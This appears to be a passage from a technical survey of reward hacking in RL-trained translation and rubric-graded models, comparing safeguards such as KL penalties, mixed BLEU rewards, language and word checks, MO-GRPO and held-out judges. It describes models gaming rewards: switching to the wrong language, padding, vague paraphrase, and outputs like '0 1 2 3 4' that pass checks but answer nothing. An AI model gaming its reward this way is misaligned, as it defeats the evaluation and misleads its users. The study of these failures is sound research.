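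Vague paraphrases are harder to identify as a failure. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained translators that write out their reasoning first. When COMET or COMETKiwi was the only reward, the reward rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute this to vague wording and words copied from the source. A falling BLEU score alone doesn't prove that, since BLEU also gives good paraphrases low scores, such as the one about the feline. Li and colleagues also saw BLEU fall as COMETKiwi rose in their news translation experiments, and they interpret this as the model exploring freer translations. Their interpretation is somewhat easier to defend because COMETKiwi was not their reward, but settling either case would require human ratings.

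### A reward that changes during training

Retraining the reward model on the generator's latest outputs reduces distribution shift, but it also changes what earns a reward. Li and colleagues retrained their reward model before each new round of training to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of the current generator. As the two sets of translations become more alike, the remaining differences may have little to do with quality, but the next round still rewards the generator for removing them.

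GPT-4o's average rating of their subtitle translations rose from 3.26 to 3.68 out of 5 between the first and second rounds, then fell to 3.53 in the third, with declines in accuracy, completeness, coherence and style. COMETKiwi scores rose slightly in the third round, from 66.27 to 66.49, so the two measures conflict on whether the translations got worse. Reward scores can't resolve the conflict because the old and retrained reward models score on different scales. A related problem occurs when critics learn from their own changing predictions, and slow-moving target networks reduce it.

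### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Training maximizes

E[R(y)] − β × E[log(π(y | x; θ) / π₀(y | x))]

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model and both averages are over the current model's outputs. An output that has become more likely than it was at the start loses some of its reward. The best possible policy under this objective is proportional to

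π₀(y | x) × exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose a good Chinese translation has a starting probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.8, while a Korean one has a starting probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1. With β at 0.1, the Chinese translation remains about 68 times as likely as the Korean one, but with β at 0.01, the Korean one becomes almost a million times as likely. The penalty therefore delays exploitation or prevents it depending on β, and the right value depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which is usually unknown.

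GRPO generally estimates the penalty from each sampled output with the formula

π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

This has the same average as the log-ratio above, but it is never negative, so single estimates are less erratic.

The evidence for the KL penalty is mixed. The speech models of Elmakies and colleagues diverged without it, but the model that answered in the wrong language 92% of the time was trained with a penalty weight of 0.01. That weight was probably too small to matter, since GRPO rescales each group's rewards to a similar spread. Ye and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not stop their translation models' reasoning from collapsing into stock phrases. In one translation direction, three templates accounted for about 73% of all the reasoning the model wrote.

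Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training earlier. It limited how far the policy moved, but at a given distance the true score was no higher than without the penalty, although they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. The penalty also holds back both good and bad changes, and it requires keeping the frozen copy in memory and running it on every sampled output.

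### Mixing BLEU with a learned metric

BLEU and learned metrics have different faults, so an output that exploits one often scores badly on the other. A Korean sentence may satisfy COMETKiwi, but it shares almost nothing with a Chinese reference. Ye and colleagues used the reward

R = F + BLEU + COMET − λ × repetition

F is 1 if the output has the required format and −1 if it doesn't. Badly formatted outputs get −2 in place of the two metrics. The repetition term is the share of 20-token sequences in the reasoning that repeat earlier ones. With this reward, BLEU and COMET rose together, so training avoided the earlier conflict between them. Because both metrics were part of the reward, their rise doesn't show that readers would prefer the result.

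The retraining experiments of Li and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. They gave the reward model a second output that predicts BLEU and trained both outputs together, by adding the average absolute error of the BLEU prediction to the pairwise loss. The generator's reward then no longer required a reference for each new sample. The table shows results on news:

| Training | BLEU, English to Chinese | COMETKiwi, English to Chinese | BLEU, Chinese to English | COMETKiwi, Chinese to English |
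|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Maximum likelihood | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Preference reward, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Preference reward, round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

Adding predicted BLEU raised the final BLEU score by 9 and 7 points and also raised COMETKiwi slightly, so the two goals did not conflict here. The improvement over plain maximum likelihood was only about 1 point of BLEU, and it took three rounds of training with a very large reward model. Training the BLEU predictor still requires references. A mixed reward also keeps BLEU's bias against good paraphrases, though with less weight.

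### Checking the language and the words

When the fault is known, a developer can test for it directly. Liu and colleagues added two checks to MetricX in a method called WALAR. An output in the wrong language gets −25, the lowest possible MetricX score. Any other output gets

R = MetricX + 20 × 2a/(m + n)

where m is the number of tokens in the source, n is the number in the translation, and a is the number of pairs that a multilingual network matches in meaning. If a six-token source and a six-token translation have five matching pairs, the fraction is 0.83. Adding four invented tokens to the translation lowers it to 0.63, which costs about 4 points of reward. Omissions reduce the number of matches and so lower the score as well.

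The new check rewards output that mixes languages, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. Ordinary language identification often misses such mixtures, so Liu and colleagues added another tool that finds and removes foreign passages before scoring.

The ablation shows how closing one gap in the learned reward can expose another. spBLEU is a version of BLEU designed to work across many languages, and the XCOMET score here counts outputs in the wrong language as complete failures. Both scores are averaged over translations from a set of representative languages.

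| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| All three parts | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

With only the language check, XCOMET improved, but spBLEU fell below its starting value because the model padded its translations (the references average 62 tokens). Adding the word check corrected the length. Its weight needed tuning, since raising it from 20 to 25 lowered validation spBLEU from 19.71 to 16.66.

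For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the new translations in 42% of cases and the old ones in 24%. For English to Kannada, they preferred the new ones in 51% and the old ones in 10%. The gain is therefore real, but much of it did not require reinforcement learning. Sampling 32 translations of each sentence and training by maximum likelihood on the one with the highest reward achieved about 70% of the improvement in average spBLEU. However developers use the checks, the checks cover only faults that someone has already noticed.

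### Putting rewards on the same scale

In the experiments of Ichihara and colleagues, the readability score dominated because it varied more than BLEURT did. GRPO adds the rewards first and standardizes the sum. Their method, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

A = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − group mean of Rᵢ) / (group standard deviation of Rᵢ)

Suppose two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Under GRPO, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training. Under MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71.

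The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on English to Chinese. Win rates come from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each model's translations with those of the starting model. The last two columns repeat the test with a large penalty for text in any other language:

| Training | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
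| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Rescaling and the language penalty each fixed most of the problem, and using both helped only a little more. Rescaling has the advantage that nobody has to predict what will go wrong, and it adds almost no computation. Fixed scales estimated from earlier data worked nearly as well as scales computed for each group.

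But rescaling only helps if at least one of the rewards detects the fault, so it could not have helped the model trained on MetricX alone. Equal weights are also wrong when one goal matters more, and MO-GRPO is still sensitive to very small standard deviations, as GRPO is. When the rewards conflict, the model may learn almost nothing. In a test of MO-GRPO that paired a reward model favouring long answers with a reward for normal length, Llama's reward-model score only moved from 5.26 to 5.28, and its length score stayed at 0.42. All the evaluation was automatic.

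### Retraining the reward model

Li and colleagues treat retraining as a contest between two networks, as in a generative adversarial network. The reward model r tries to lower the following quantity and the generator tries to raise it, within a limit on the KL divergence from the starting model:

E[r(generator's output)] − E[r(strong translator's output)]

Each round has four steps:

1. Translate the training sentences with the current generator and pair the results with the strong translator's versions.
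2. Remove pairs that are nearly identical, and add some of the generator's outputs from earlier rounds.
3. Train the reward model to score the strong translations higher.
4. Freeze the reward model and train the generator on it with GRPO.

The older outputs stop the reward model from forgetting faults that the generator has already unlearned. If it forgot them, they could return.

On subtitles, retraining scored 3.68 after the second round and 3.53 after the third, both better than the 3.46 from maximum-likelihood training. Retraining also did less damage to other languages. On Chinese-German medical text, which was not part of the training, GPT-4o's rating fell from 2.94 to 2.81 after maximum-likelihood training on subtitles, but only to 2.93 after three rounds of retraining.

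The method takes a lot of computation because every round requires new translations and new training runs for the 72-billion-parameter reward model and the generator. Because of the decline in the third round, developers also need an outside measure to decide when to stop. Predicting BLEU seems to have made the news experiments steadier by giving the reward model a fixed target alongside a changing comparison.

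### Stopping early with a held-out judge

Developers can't tell when to stop training from the reward the model trains on. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, that reward was at or near its highest value at the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked long before. Developers can instead score checkpoints at regular intervals with a judge not used in training and keep the best one. This limits the damage but doesn't change what the reward encourages. It also requires many calls to expensive models, and the judge must not share the training reward's faults.

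Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the model itself. They show the model the rubric, let it write ten responses o to each of 300 prompts, and calculate the average per token of

log π(o | prompt) − log π(o | prompt, rubric)

The value is usually negative, because the responses are more likely when the model can see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write such responses without the rubric. Within each run, the value's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the value and the score peaked within 100 steps of each other. This method works only where a rubric or something similar describes a good answer, and the main evidence comes from four runs with one random seed each.

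### Why some reward errors do little harm

Despite these failures, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that training does not always need an accurate reward. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial rubrics, using 12 graders chosen from 52 candidates. Three leading models then scored the trained models. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive grader, scored on average within 0.01 of those trained with the best grader, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemma's estimated grading cost was 98.8% lower than that of the leading models. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a new project might not do as well.

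Part of the explanation is that the "cheap" models were not necessarily weak. The 12 candidates here included GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but not GPT-4o-mini. The runs also lasted about 100 steps, whereas the HealthBench score in the other study started to fall only after step 200. The steps may not be equal in size, but Plesner and colleagues do not claim that their result holds for longer training.

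The two studies also measured different errors. Plesner and colleagues compared the graders on a fixed set of responses, which shows how often a grader is wrong before training gives the model a reason to look for its mistakes. If those mistakes are random, training can average them out. Suppose an accurate check would pass an output with probability p, and a fraction ε of the results flip at random. The average reward is then

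ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

For any ε below one half, a better output still earns more on average. Flipping 20% of results shrinks the average difference in reward to 60% of its original size. In an earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues cite, flipping up to 20% of code test results at random lowered the final score by only about a point.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied consistent errors, which do not average out. They classified 53,447 cases in which a grader credited a criterion the whole panel rejected. In 36%, the response met only part of the criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, the grader credited something the response did not say. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A model that learns to mention every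 topic briefly can repeatedly earn all three kinds of undeserved credit.

Plesner and colleagues' results contain a sign of this difference. On difficult HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed equally well with the leading models (F1 of 0.76 for each). Training Qwen3 8B with Gemma as the grader gave one of the best results, but training it on its own judgments left it worse than before. Agreement on fixed responses therefore did not predict which grader was safe to train on. Plesner and colleagues did not test why the two graders led to different results, so exploitation is only one possible explanation.

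### Accurate graders and exact checks

Even a perfect grader can't correct for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader against the original model. The three panel models rated the trained model higher on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but rated the original higher on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

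In the rubrics the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Plesner and colleagues would not have detected this failure, because their final scores also came from rubrics.

Training can raise the reward while making answers worse even when the reward is not learned. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests with an added constraint that a short program can check exactly, such as including five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one such request with little more than "0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check but explains nothing. Training on these checks raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9%, averaged over five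 model configurations. Answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Their remedy uses the frozen starting model to test whether a response still looks like an answer to the request. Before training, that model answers each request once with the constraint and once without. The researchers then compute each answer's average log-probability per token, given only the request without the constraint. These two values normally set a lower and an upper limit. During training, a response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its log-probability falls between the limits. A response above the upper limit earns no bonus, because rewarding high probability without a limit had led to repetitive text.

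With this reward, answer quality stayed at 4.59, but the share of satisfied constraints rose only to 34.6%, a gain less than half the size of the original. The first model had satisfied some constraints at the expense of answer quality.
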